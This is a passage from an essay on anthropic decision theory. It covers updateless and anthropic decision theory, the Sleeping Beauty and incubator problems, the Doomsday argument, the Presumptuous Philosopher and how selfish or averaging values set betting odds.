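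Anyone who accepts this still has to explain why a decider should follow a plan that looks worse given what she now knows. Armstrong argues that the ten would have bound themselves to the plan beforehand if they could, and that a person can simply decide to be consistent. People in the incubator had no chance to commit themselves, so Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. On this principle, they should choose as they would if an earlier version of themselves had made a plan. The principle is plausible, but a causal decision theorist who rejects commitments made after the fact has little reason to accept it.

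### The independence axiom

The standard case for maximising expected utility relies on the independence axiom. According to this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives you B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C is. This is reasonable if only one of a gamble's two outcomes will happen, because C then can't make A any better or worse.

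In 2009, Dai noticed that this justification seems to fail if p is the probability of being at one place in the world rather than another. Both places are real, so what happens at one can affect the other or how much you care about it.

In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you're the original and vaccine B if you're the copy. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine. To make the problem definite, suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. Since you will both press the same button, A and B each have a 1/2 chance of protecting at least one of you, while C is certain to protect one of you.

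If we describe the buttons by what they do for you, button A gives you vaccine A, and button C gives you an even chance of either vaccine, depending on whether you are the original. You have no preference between the vaccines, so the independence axiom implies that you should be indifferent between buttons A and C, even though C is clearly better.

The problem disappears if each outcome describes what happens to both people. "Both get vaccine A" has a value of 1/2, "one gets each vaccine" has a value of 1, and each button leads to one of these outcomes or to "both get vaccine B". The calculation no longer uses the probability of being the original. Dai suggested that such probabilities would need a new meaning within an extended decision theory, and that until they had one, it wasn't clear what people were disagreeing about in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

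*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) goes much further and argues that we should give up expected utility altogether. It objects to rescuing the axiom by redescribing outcomes, because one could explain away any violation by adding details such as regret. This objection has some force when the added detail is a feeling. But in the vaccine example, the added detail is which vaccine the other person gets, and that was part of your goal from the start.

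The post's main argument is more relevant to UDT. It starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans (dynamic consistency) and each of its choices depends only on what is still possible. Hammond calls the second condition consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. An agent that gave up this condition could therefore carry out its plans and still violate independence. Edward McClennen defended this option in 1990 as "resolute choice".

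The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem face the same trade-off. Once they learn that they are deciders, the rounds in which they aren't are no longer possible, and by the second condition they should ignore those rounds. If they do, they will abandon their plan to say no, and an outsider could profit from this. Before the toss, they would be willing to give up as much as $150 of the donation to make sure that everybody says no. Afterwards, each decider would be willing to give up as much as $210 to let everybody say yes. If the outsider charged $50 each time, the charity would get $450 on average, instead of the $700 it would get if they kept to the plan.

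A resolute group avoids this loss by counting the excluded rounds. It can do so and still maximise expected utility, because SUDT is itself a rule for maximising expected utility. SUDT's rankings satisfy independence as long as the gambles are over the outcomes of complete policies. Independence fails only if we evaluate one person's action, or one branch of the plan, separately from the rest. Scott Garrabrant goes further in a 2022 comment that the post quotes. He thinks every argument for utility functions mistakenly assumes that people stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out.

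It also matters in practice that an agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans, because an AI that expects to abandon a good policy after an observation has a motive to change its own code beforehand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT.

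### Are linked deciders a reference class?

To use UDT, an agent has to identify everything that depends on its output. One might object that this set is just a reference class under another name.

Still, both normally include the reasoner and others like it in some respect, and including the wrong ones can lead to a bad result. Both also have borderline cases. Dai mentions a program that returns only the first bit of S's output. If S answers with a whole sentence, it is unclear whether this program counts as another instance of the same decider. But UDT doesn't require an answer, because it is enough to know how the program's behaviour would change if S returned something different.

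Something belongs in this set if what it does depends on the agent's choice, whether or not it is sentient. In the example of the coin and the three chimpanzees, adding the chimpanzees or the technicians to the reference class changed the person's credence in heads. But if she has to choose a button, none of the chimpanzees or technicians will press one because of her choice, so they aren't linked to it, however conscious they are. A machine that copies her choice is linked to it even if it has no experiences.

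The two sets also have different roles in the calculation. Extra members of a reference class can change the result even if they do nothing. Suppose that in Psy-Kosh's problem the organiser also runs a thousand simulations of the deciders after tails and deletes their answers without reading them. The simulations are linked to the deciders, but their answers affect nothing, so yes is still worth $550 and no $700. UDT also works in some cases with infinitely many observers, because it never calculates a fraction of them. Armstrong notes that SSA and SIA break down in such cases, while a decision theory of this kind works as usual if utilities are bounded.

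Treating the instances with input X as a reference class and applying SSA to it would rule out worlds with no such instances and otherwise leave the prior unchanged. Bostrom rejected reference classes this narrow.

The objection is stronger when the deciders aren't identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. Suppose two similar people are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe they will choose alike, they both cooperate, which makes the belief true. But if both believe they will choose differently, each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

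A linking can also apply to some decisions and not others. In one of Armstrong's examples, two agents are offered a coupon, and each may value it at five pence more than its face value because of its colour. They can assume that they will decide alike if the price is low enough for both to buy or high enough for both to refuse, but not if it falls in the five-pence range in between. The linking therefore depends on the coupon's price, whereas membership of a reference class normally wouldn't.

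But the facts about dependence don't always determine which linking to accept. Armstrong observes that causal decision theorists can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe this both defect, and the outcome doesn't prove them wrong. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), agents should accept a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, which allows both players to cooperate. For such agents, who counts as linked depends partly on what they are willing to assume about each other. If they also want different things, they need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating, which ADT doesn't provide.

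## How an agent's values set its betting odds

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong argues that the most she will pay depends on what she values, and that we can work it out without settling what she should believe. One would otherwise expect her limit to reflect her credence in tails, so that a halfer would pay up to £1/2 and a thirder up to £2/3.

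Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the non-anthropic probabilities of the possible worlds, meaning those an outsider would give them. For Beauty, heads and tails each get 1/2. ADT also uses her utility function and the links between her decisions. Her waking selves are identical, so they will all give the same answer to the same offer. She then maximises expected utility in the usual way, without using the probability that today is Monday.

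In the comments on the 2017 post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong agrees that ADT is a fragment of UDT. He meant ADT to reach philosophers who work on anthropic probability, using assumptions they would find natural. Seven philosophy journals rejected the ADT paper, and Armstrong thought some reviewers were too committed to probabilities to like an approach based on decisions.

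### What the coupon is worth to a cause

Suppose Beauty is devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, and doesn't care about her own welfare or anybody else's. On Sunday she considers buying the coupon for £x at every waking. She would buy one coupon and lose £x if the coin landed heads, or buy two and gain £2(1 − x) if it landed tails.

expected gain = 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

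This is positive if x is below 2/3. At 60p, the cause gains 10p on average, and at 70p it loses 5p. Beauty therefore pays as much as a thirder would, although the only probability she uses is 1/2.

A Beauty who adds up everyone's welfare has the same limit, because gains to Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty both count in full. This limit only requires that she not mind which of her waking selves benefits. She can still resent someone else, such as Cinderella, getting a chocolate bar. If she did care about everyone, she would also have to count the seller's losses, which is why Armstrong makes the seller an unconscious machine.

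These figures assume that Beauty values each extra pound equally. If she has only £2 and values wealth by its logarithm, she will buy as long as (2 − x)(4 − 2x) is greater than 4, so she will pay up to about £0.59. If she has £100, she will pay up to about £0.665.

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, criticises betting arguments about Beauty for treating money as if it were utility. In Abramowitz's version, Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. To maximise her expected money, she should stake everything, which will ruin her half the time. To make her wealth grow as fast as possible over many experiments, she should stake a third, the value of b that maximises:

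log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b)

Sleeping Beauty can derive this formula from Sunday's point of view, with a probability of 1/2 for heads and two bets after tails, or from the point of view of a single waking, with a probability of 1/3 for heads. So risk aversion about money changes how much she bets, but bets after tails still count double because the bets at both wakings affect the same total wealth.

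### Why she should stick to Sunday's price

Beauty does the calculation on Sunday but buys the coupons later. ADT connects the two with a principle of consistency over time, which Armstrong calls anthropic diachronic consistency. Under this principle, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. The main reason to accept it is that outsiders can exploit someone whose preferences change predictably, as they could in Psy-Kosh's problem. Beauty could enforce her plan by putting money in escrow or making a public promise, and a program could rewrite its own decision procedure. Sunday's Beauty can commit both her Monday and Tuesday selves, though Monday's Beauty can't commit Tuesday's because the drug will make her forget.

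The weakest point is the assumption that waking up gives Beauty no good reason to change her mind. In *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a 2011 post, Armstrong stated the principle for two selves with the same knowledge and preferences. A commenter objected that the waking Beauty has information that Sunday's Beauty lacks, so it makes sense for her to choose differently. A reply suggested applying the principle to conditional decisions, which specify what to do given each possible piece of information. This deals with the objection, but it brings the principle very close to UDT's advice to choose a policy. Someone who thinks a person need not follow a policy after learning more will reject both.

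People in the incubator have no Sunday on which to make a plan, so Armstrong needs the irrelevance of outside details, the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter. Suppose Beauty has also forgotten her life before Monday, and somebody offers to sell her those memories just until she decides about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't buy them, since nothing in them would affect her decision. If so, people in the incubator should pay whatever an earlier Beauty would have wanted them to pay for the coupon.

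But giving the incubator an earlier Beauty adds another copy, and Armstrong admitted in 2011 that some people would object to this. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether extra copies make a difference, so it is risky to assume that the copies don't matter.

The third principle, the irrelevance of inside details, is only for agents whose copies disagree about which outcomes are better, such as selfish agents. It applies when two problems have the same set-up, allow the same linked decisions and give each agent the same utility from each of those decisions. If all the agents know this, they should make the same decisions in both problems.

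A causal decision theorist can object that treating decisions as linked tacitly relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that all agents, including causal decision theorists, would want others to follow the principle, so selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. This is the weakest of the three defences, because an agent may want everyone else to keep a deal and still do better by breaking it, which is how a causal decision theorist sees the prisoner's dilemma.

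### Averaging instead of adding

Now suppose Beauty wants to maximize the average welfare of her waking selves, and counts Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's as two people. After heads, the average falls by x. After tails, each of the two gains 1 − x, so the average rises by the same amount.

expected gain = 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

She will pay up to £1/2, like a halfer, although she agrees with the paperclip maker about the coin and about how many coupons she will buy.

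A commenter on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, a later post by Armstrong, complained that the theory mixes up anthropics and morality. Another commenter answered with a case that involves no copies or memory loss. Agent A guesses how a fair coin landed. If A correctly guesses heads, A gets $100. If A correctly guesses tails, two strangers, B and C, get $100 each. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about B and C, even though A's values clearly don't affect the coin. This seems a good answer, as long as we distinguish the price an agent would pay for a coupon from the agent's credence.

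Beauty may also care about people outside the experiment. Suppose her average includes Ω others, who exist however the coin lands and whom the coupon doesn't affect. Buying the coupon then lowers the average by x/(1 + Ω) after heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails. She is indifferent when these are equal, so:

highest price = 2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

Her limit is £1/2 with no outsiders, about £0.57 with one and £0.65 with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows.

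Widening the reference class under SSA has the same effect. With n outsiders in the class, Bostrom's method gave Beauty a credence of (n + 2)/(3n + 4) in heads. Her credence in tails is therefore 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is also the formula for the price. The two match exactly because SSA divides the number of Beauty's wakings by the size of the class, and the averager divides her total winnings by the size of the population. Armstrong concludes that a paradox of SSA closely resembles a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism, namely that changing whom one cares about changes what one should do.

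This is some progress, because people expect their values to determine whom they care about, but it is hard to see why a choice about whom to count should be evidence of how a coin landed. The averager still has to decide whom to count, though, and ADT doesn't help her do it. If she counts Sunday's Beauty as a separate person, Ω is 1 and her limit is £4/7 instead of £1/2. The history of the problem is then relevant after all, because it has changed the value of the consequences.

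If she counts everybody, averaging and adding give almost the same answer. With eight billion outsiders, her limit is less than a billionth of a pound below £2/3. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism when a large enough population is unaffected by a choice. Critical-level utilitarianism adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds some fixed level. Buying a coupon doesn't change how many people exist, so the fixed level cancels out and Beauty only has to add up gains and losses.

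Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the unaffected population is enormous, since it can include past people, animals and distant aliens. If they are right, only someone who averages over a small group will bet like a halfer. In an example from *Against Self-Location* (2024), the copies instead care more about winnings that go to heavier copies, so they bet as if they were more likely to be heavy.

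### The Doomsday argument as a choice of coupons

The Doomsday argument relies on SSA, so an average utilitarian should behave as if she accepted the argument. To show this, Armstrong offers her a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that would ensure humanity's survival happens, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event happens. Both events have probability p. Let L be the number of people who will ever live if humanity survives, and S the smaller number if it doesn't.

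Whoever adds up welfare is indifferent between the coupons. An averager has to divide each payment by the number of people in the world where she receives it:

- The survival coupon is worth p/L.
- The unrelated coupon is worth p × (p/L + (1 − p)/S).

The unrelated coupon is worth more because it sometimes pays in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average more. Neal sets L at 100 trillion, S at 100 billion and p at 1/2, which makes the unrelated coupon worth about 500 times as much as the survival coupon. The averager will choose the unrelated coupon unless the survival coupon pays more than about £500.

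*The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* calculates what someone would infer from her choices if they thought she was adding up welfare. They would conclude that her probability for humanity's survival was:

apparent probability = (p/L) / (p/L + (1 − p)/S)

With the same figures, this is about 0.001, which matches the credence given by the Doomsday argument. But her credence is still 1/2, and her bets on anything unconnected with survival look normal. The apparent probability also depends on whether her average covers all humans, all mammals or only people who share her name, just as the Doomsday argument depends on the reference class.

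The effect also appears when she chooses between using a resource now and saving it until after the possible disaster. Someone who adds up welfare will save it if its value would more than double. By the calculation in *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, an averager needs it to become L/S + 1 times as valuable, or 1,001 times with Neal's figures.

In another case from the post, a world government fears painful but non-fatal gamma-ray bursts and commits itself to creating a vast number of extra people if they happen. Under SSA, this commitment makes the bursts less likely, which is absurd. But the policy makes sense if the government wants to maximise average welfare, because adding people who weren't hurt raises the average. That is still a strange goal, but anyone who finds the policy repugnant can reject average utilitarianism without finding a mistake in a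 probability calculation.

The large populations described by Tarsney and Thomas would remove most of this strangeness. Suppose the averager also counts 10,000 trillion animals and aliens who exist whether or not humanity survives. Her apparent probability of survival rises from 0.001 to about 0.4975, and she will accept the survival coupon if it pays half a penny more than the other coupon. She acts as if she believes in doom only if she leaves out nearly all of these animals and aliens.

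Armstrong infers that there is no added risk of extinction, because the averager doesn't believe in one, even though her actions could suggest that she does. A commenter on the later post replied that the original argument is about updating on one's birth rank, not about preferences. The commenter is right that ADT doesn't identify a mistake in the update. But ADT does show that a person can choose between the coupons without the update, and that someone who acts as though doom were near may have unusual values rather than unusual beliefs.

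Armstrong's reason for setting the update aside starts from the idea that a probability is supposed to measure what "I" should expect to see. One way to make that precise is to attach a penalty to wrong predictions. If I have copies, I then have to decide whether to add up their penalties or average them. Adding leads to SIA and averaging to SSA, so on this view there is no further fact about which assumption is right. The coupon calculations don't require this stronger claim about belief.

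### A bettor that values no experience

The paperclip maker's odds don't depend on anyone's experiences, including its own if it has any. We can replace Beauty with a program that researchers run once after heads and twice after tails, erasing its memory between runs. If £1 buys 100 paperclips, buying the coupon at 60p on every run loses 60 paperclips after heads and gains 80 after tails, for an average gain of 10. The break-even price is £2/3 per coupon. The program's designers can calculate this without deciding whether it is conscious or an observer, or whether two runs would be two observers or one.

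The program's limit depends on how the payments combine. Suppose the seller cancels duplicate orders, so that after tails the program pays for only one coupon and receives only one payout. It then loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, so its limit falls to £1/2, even though the coin and the number of runs are the same. Dai's oracle changed its answer for the same reason when officials in the town hall read only one of its three outputs.

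The program also has definite odds on what day it is. Suppose each run can buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if it is Monday. After heads, the program buys one coupon and gains £(1 − x). After tails, it buys two, one of which pays, and gains £(1 − 2x).

expected gain = 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (1 − 2x) = 1 − 3x/2

The limit is again £2/3, matching the credence in Monday under SIA. An agent that averages over its own runs would pay up to £3/4, matching the credence under SSA. Someone watching either agent bet might think it has a belief about what day it is, but neither agent uses such a belief in its calculation.

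The program's betting odds are only as definite as its goal. If its designers never specified whether the second hundred paperclips are worth as much as the first, the coupon has no definite value to the program, even if its model of the experiment is perfect. The program also needs ordinary beliefs about the world, such as the outsider's probability for the coin. If the coin is biased and lands tails with probability q, the program's limit for the tails coupon is 2q/(1 + q).

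### Agents that are not identical

So far, Beauty's waking selves have been exact copies who know they will decide alike. To extend the theory to agents that differ, Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with everyone else who bears it. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand. But if you and the other agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would have wanted you all to take every such brand you could get.

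No such brands exist, but agents who can commit themselves may get the same benefits from self-confirming linkings, which come true if everyone involved believes them. An ADT agent that accepts a linking assumes it holds and maximises expected utility, still using the non-anthropic probabilities. The ancestor makes accepting a linking attractive, but agents who have never shared an ancestor or a goal may wonder why they should care what a common ancestor would have wanted.

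Requiring a linking to confirm itself prevents agents from assuming they will choose alike when relying on that assumption could make it false. In Armstrong's example of the coloured coupon, the five-pence range for two cause-driven agents runs from £2/3 to about £0.72. If they assume at a price of £0.68 that they will choose alike, an agent who likes the colour may buy while the other refuses, which makes the assumption false. If they don't assume it, neither buys, so they choose alike anyway.

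A harder problem arises when several linkings would confirm themselves. Suppose one machine wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each has to press Left or Right without communicating:

| | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Both press Left | 300 | 100 |
| Both press Right | 100 | 300 |
| They press different buttons | 0 | 0 |

If both machines believe that both will press Left, each does best by pressing Left, and the belief comes true. The same goes for Right. Both machines prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better, and if each insists on the one it prefers, they get nothing. Being willing to accept a self-confirming linking doesn't determine which one they should accept.

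Identical copies with the same strategy avoid this problem, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense. For other agents, Armstrong assumes a single agreed way to divide the gains, and therefore presents this part of ADT as a practical proposal rather than a theory of how agents ought to decide. Even with the coloured coupons, if the agents are only likely to choose alike, those who like the colour may prefer a different linking from those who don't. It isn't clear whether they should settle on a linking before or after finding out which group they are in.

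In the discussion of *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, a commenter who thought the problem of uncertainty about one's location was solved listed bargaining and blackmail last among the open problems, and called them "pretty much warfare and chaos". Armstrong doubted that anyone would find much of a clean theory of either.

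## Agents that care about themselves

An indexical value is a preference that one can state only with a word such as "I" or "now", for example "I want to be the one who gets paid". The paperclip maker had no such values, and neither did the Beauties who added up or averaged everybody's welfare. Most people seem to have indexical values, which are hard to fit into a theory that ranks whole worlds.

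Suppose the incubator's coin lands tails, and somebody offers to give £1 to one of the two people it has created. A utility function over worlds can rank giving the money to the first room above giving it to the second, below it, or equal to it. In each case, both people have the same ranking. If payment to the first room ranks higher, the person in the second room will also want the money to go to the first room. For each person to want the money for themselves rather than for their copy, the two need opposite rankings. Armstrong compares them to nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things.

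This is why Armstrong's consistency principle doesn't cover selfish copies and the irrelevance of inside details has to take its place. The tails coupon is a fairly easy case because both copies buy it and win, so neither gains at the other's expense.

### Two readings of "selfish"

Even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of herself, or she would have no reason to do anything. Armstrong gives the two people whom the incubator might create the names Beauty and Snow White. They are otherwise identical. After heads, the machine creates only one of them, and each is equally likely. After tails, it creates both. If everyone who exists pays £x for the coupon, Beauty values the results as follows:

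| World | Probability | If she is physically selfish | If she is psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so a world without it is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White in the world where only Snow White exists, because Snow White has the same mind as her. After tails, both kinds of Beauty care only about themselves.

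- Physically selfish: expected gain = 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4
- Psychologically selfish: expected gain = 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

The first Beauty pays up to £2/3, like a thirder, and the second pays up to £1/2, like a halfer. Buying the coupon at 60p is worth 5p to the first and costs the second 10p.

The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same expected gain as someone who averages the copies' welfare. The physically selfish Beauty has half the expected gain of someone who adds it up. The halving doesn't change the most she will pay, but it does change the most that people with mixed motives will pay. Someone who gives equal weight to total welfare and psychological selfishness will pay up to 60p, while someone who gives equal weight to the two kinds of selfishness will pay only up to about 57p.

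Armstrong originally held that all selfish agents should pay at most £1/2. The LessWrong user Beluga argued for £2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014). Beluga imagined a gnome in each of two rooms before the coin toss. A gnome is twice as likely to see a person appear after tails as after heads, so when it sees one, its credence in tails rises to 2/3. This update isn't anthropic, because the gnome would exist either way. The gnome then adopts the person's selfish goal and advises paying up to £2/3, and Beluga saw no reason for the person to ignore the advice.

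One reply changed the thought experiment so that each gnome adopts the goals of the nearest human. A gnome in an empty room then counts the loss to the human next door, and its price limit falls to £1/2. A commenter objected that a selfish person is indifferent to worlds where she doesn't exist, so this gnome would be advising her partly on someone else's behalf. The thought experiment can't settle the dispute, because it has to assume whom a gnome cares about when its room is empty.

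Beluga later wondered whether both kinds of egoist might be coherent, and suggested that caring about everyone in subjectively identical circumstances leads to the thirder's price. Armstrong's psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about a duplicate, Snow White, but she pays the halfer's price because she cares about Snow White only when she herself doesn't exist. If she also cared about Snow White after tails, she would count a gain of 2(1 − x) there and pay up to £2/3. The price therefore depends on the worlds in which she values her psychological duplicates. Armstrong treats the two readings as definitions, and deliberately leaves aside the theories of personal identity that suggested them.

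A commenter on Beluga's post pointed out another odd feature of the £1/2 price. Suppose somebody tells Beauty that she is in the first room. Anyone created in the second room would have heard something different and would no longer be her exact duplicate. If she stops caring about that person, her limit rises to £2/3, although the room has no bearing on the coupon. The same would happen if she were told she was in the second room. If the coupon costs 60p, she can therefore predict that she will buy it once she knows her room. Before she knows, she regards that purchase as an expected loss of 10p, so she should be willing to pay almost 10p not to find out.

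### The Presumptuous Philosopher as a bettor

Bostrom used the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher to argue against SIA. In Armstrong's version, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion observers. A philosopher says the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, because he is much more likely to exist in it. He will bet on this at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

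Armstrong notes that these odds depend on how many such philosophers there are. If each universe contained exactly one, he would be more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two effects would cancel. Suppose instead that the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger contains N, where N is a trillion trillion. Each philosopher can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is the larger one.

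A philosopher who adds up everyone's welfare has an expected gain of 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × N(1 − x), so he will pay up to £N/(N + 1), almost the full pound. Armstrong doesn't find this presumptuous, because if the universe is large, a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet, and the philosopher cares about all their winnings.

Armstrong says the paradox disappears for a selfish philosopher, who doesn't care what the others win and so bets at even odds. This is right if the philosopher is psychologically selfish, because he then counts one loss in the smaller universe and one gain in the larger, and will pay up to £1/2.

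It doesn't follow if he is physically selfish. Suppose there are N bodies he might have. All of them exist in the larger universe, but each has only a 1/N chance of being the one that exists in the smaller universe. This extends Armstrong's three worlds, where N was 2:

expected gain = 1/2 × 1/N × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x)

This philosopher will pay up to £N/(N + 1), the same as the altruist. Armstrong's explanation of the altruist's bet doesn't apply to him, because he can never win more than one pound that he cares about. In nearly every case where the universe is small, he wouldn't exist to lose the bet, so he ignores those cases and accepts extreme odds. Beluga likewise accepted that the story counts against a selfish agent who pays £2/3 in the incubator, but didn't think it was a strong objection.

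A physically selfish philosopher would bet at even odds if he knew that his own body would exist whether the universe was small or large. One reader of Armstrong's paper doubted that the philosopher could know this, and imagined a button that does nothing in the small universe but, in the large one, kills everybody who wouldn't have existed if the universe had been small. Someone sure that he would exist either way could press it without fear. But if all the philosophers in the large universe were sure of this and pressed the button, only one of them would survive.

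So Armstrong's theory removes the paradox for only one of the two kinds of selfish philosopher. Anyone who shares Armstrong's intuition that a selfish person should bet at even odds has some reason to prefer the psychological reading, despite its trouble with the two rooms.

### Why a selfish agent might change itself

In a footnote, Armstrong remarks that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will want to do so. A comment on Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) gives an example. A machine is about to copy an egoist, and one of the two resulting people will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two for the other. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both of his future selves, so he wants the chooser to give the other person two units. But the chooser will also be an egoist and will take the one unit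 for himself. If the original could rewrite his values before the copying, he would make himself less selfish.

Dai's post considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on what it perceives, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and includes from the start a detailed description of the individual it is to care about.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations as it has.

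Dai argues that only the agent with the built-in description is stable. The other two would refuse to pay the $100 in the counterfactual mugging problem. The agent whose concern narrows, for example, stops caring about the tails world as soon as it sees heads, even though before the toss it would have preferred to become an agent that pays.

But the stable design doesn't fit people, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. A commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer, like a number in a computer's memory that picks out a position in a file on that computer. The number still picks out that position if someone moves the whole computer, but it picks out something else if someone copies it to a different one. This plausibly explains how a person can be selfish without a self-description. It also explains the trouble with copying, because the copy inherits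 the pointer, which now points to the copy.

Dai suggested that people may have begun with unstable selfish values and could still change them. An AI whose concern had narrowed would freeze its present values, because that is the best way to satisfy them. A person might instead decide that letting observations change what they cared about was a mistake, and return to their earlier values. If they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Dai also mentioned that people might keep their unstable decision theory because they value not having an alien one, but he drew no firm conclusion.

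### Dai's later doubts about UDT

By 2023, Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists problems that Dai had worked on and considered mostly "wide open", beginning with indexical values. UDT avoids their instability by giving the agent a utility function that can't express them. This is a reasonable choice for someone designing a machine, but it doesn't help a person who already has such values decide what to do.

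One commenter proposed that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. If the predictor in the counterfactual mugging simulates the agent, the simulation would then pay to benefit the original. Another commenter doubted that there is always an original. In the incubator there isn't one, because the machine creates both people together. Even when there is an original, a copy that kept serving it after learning it was a copy would hardly be selfish.

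The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that it always makes sense to commit oneself beforehand to caring about one's copies, so anyone who doesn't care about them is irrational. Kosoy compared selfish copies to a person who makes plans for next year and abandons them when the time comes. In both cases, different versions of one agent disagree, and a rational agent would negotiate a settlement among them. This argument is persuasive for the egoist who knows that a machine is about to copy him. It is less persuasive for people in the incubator, who had no opportunity to commit themselves and would have to accept an agreement that nobody made.

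There is also reason to doubt the argument that other agents would want to adopt UDT if they could. Suppose 99 UDT agents and one causal decision theorist meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which kind of opponent they face. With the prison sentences from the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma, the UDT agents do best to cooperate, because they would all get five years if they all defected. By cooperating, they serve an average of about 1.09 years. The causal decision theorist defects and serves three months, but she would serve a year if she switched to UDT.

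A commenter answered that the game merely favours a small group that cares only about itself over a larger one. Dai objected that a lone UDT agent among causal decision theorists gets no such advantage, so the result seems to depend on the decision theories as well as on the size of the groups. The example shows that a selfish agent who uses another theory may have a good reason not to switch to UDT, though it doesn't show that UDT leads its users to choose badly.

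Dai also pointed out that UDT assumes an agent can inspect its own source code and work out how its decisions are related to those of others. People can't do this. A commenter thought they do something similar when they vote on the grounds that democracy would fail if everyone like them stayed at home. That reasoning gives at best a rough estimate of how their decisions are related to other people's, and UDT doesn't include a method for making one.

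### What to expect when a machine keeps copying you

In 2009, Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In the 2023 discussion, Dai saw this as a possible drawback, because philosophers don't have a great record of solving ethical problems. If different ways of anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, somebody still has to say which preferences are right, or show that none are.

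Critics complain that UDT has only moved the difficulty. People normally want things for their own future, such as a good chance of getting chocolate. UDT requires them to say whether the world is better, worse or no different if it contains an extra copy of them eating slightly inferior chocolate. Few people have a view about this, and it doesn't seem to be what they were asking when they wondered what would happen to them.

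The critics also argue that some of these questions must have answers. Suppose a machine turns you into three people, labels them A, B and C, and then keeps doing the same to each of them. After many rounds, you will remember being A in some proportion of them. It seems reasonable to ask beforehand what that proportion will be, and whether it would change if A's brain ran on thicker computer chips, but a theory that only ranks worlds provides no answer to either question.

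One reply is that an outsider can say exactly who will remember what, and that there is no further fact to predict. After ten rounds there are 59,049 people, of whom one remembers being A every time and 1,024 have never been A. A critic can accept these numbers and still want to know which memories to expect.

Another reply is that remembered frequencies can be a poor guide to action. Suppose the machine asks each of the three to guess whether they are A, gives cake to those who guess correctly, and then deletes B and C, so that only A enters the next round. The survivor always remembers having been A. But if all three guess "not A", two people get cake in every round, while only one does if they all guess "A". The critic answered that deleting B and C is cheating, because a third of all the people who saw their label saw "A". That answer is fair, but it relies on a rule about which people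 to count.

*udt can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) tries to reconcile the two sides. In its game, a machine has a 1/(N + 1) chance of turning you into N² copies, and otherwise nothing happens. With N = 10, you have a 1 in 11 chance of becoming 100 people. You can choose to receive a dollar per copy if the copying happens, or a dollar if it doesn't. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again. With N = 10, SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 against finding yourself among the copies, and SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor.

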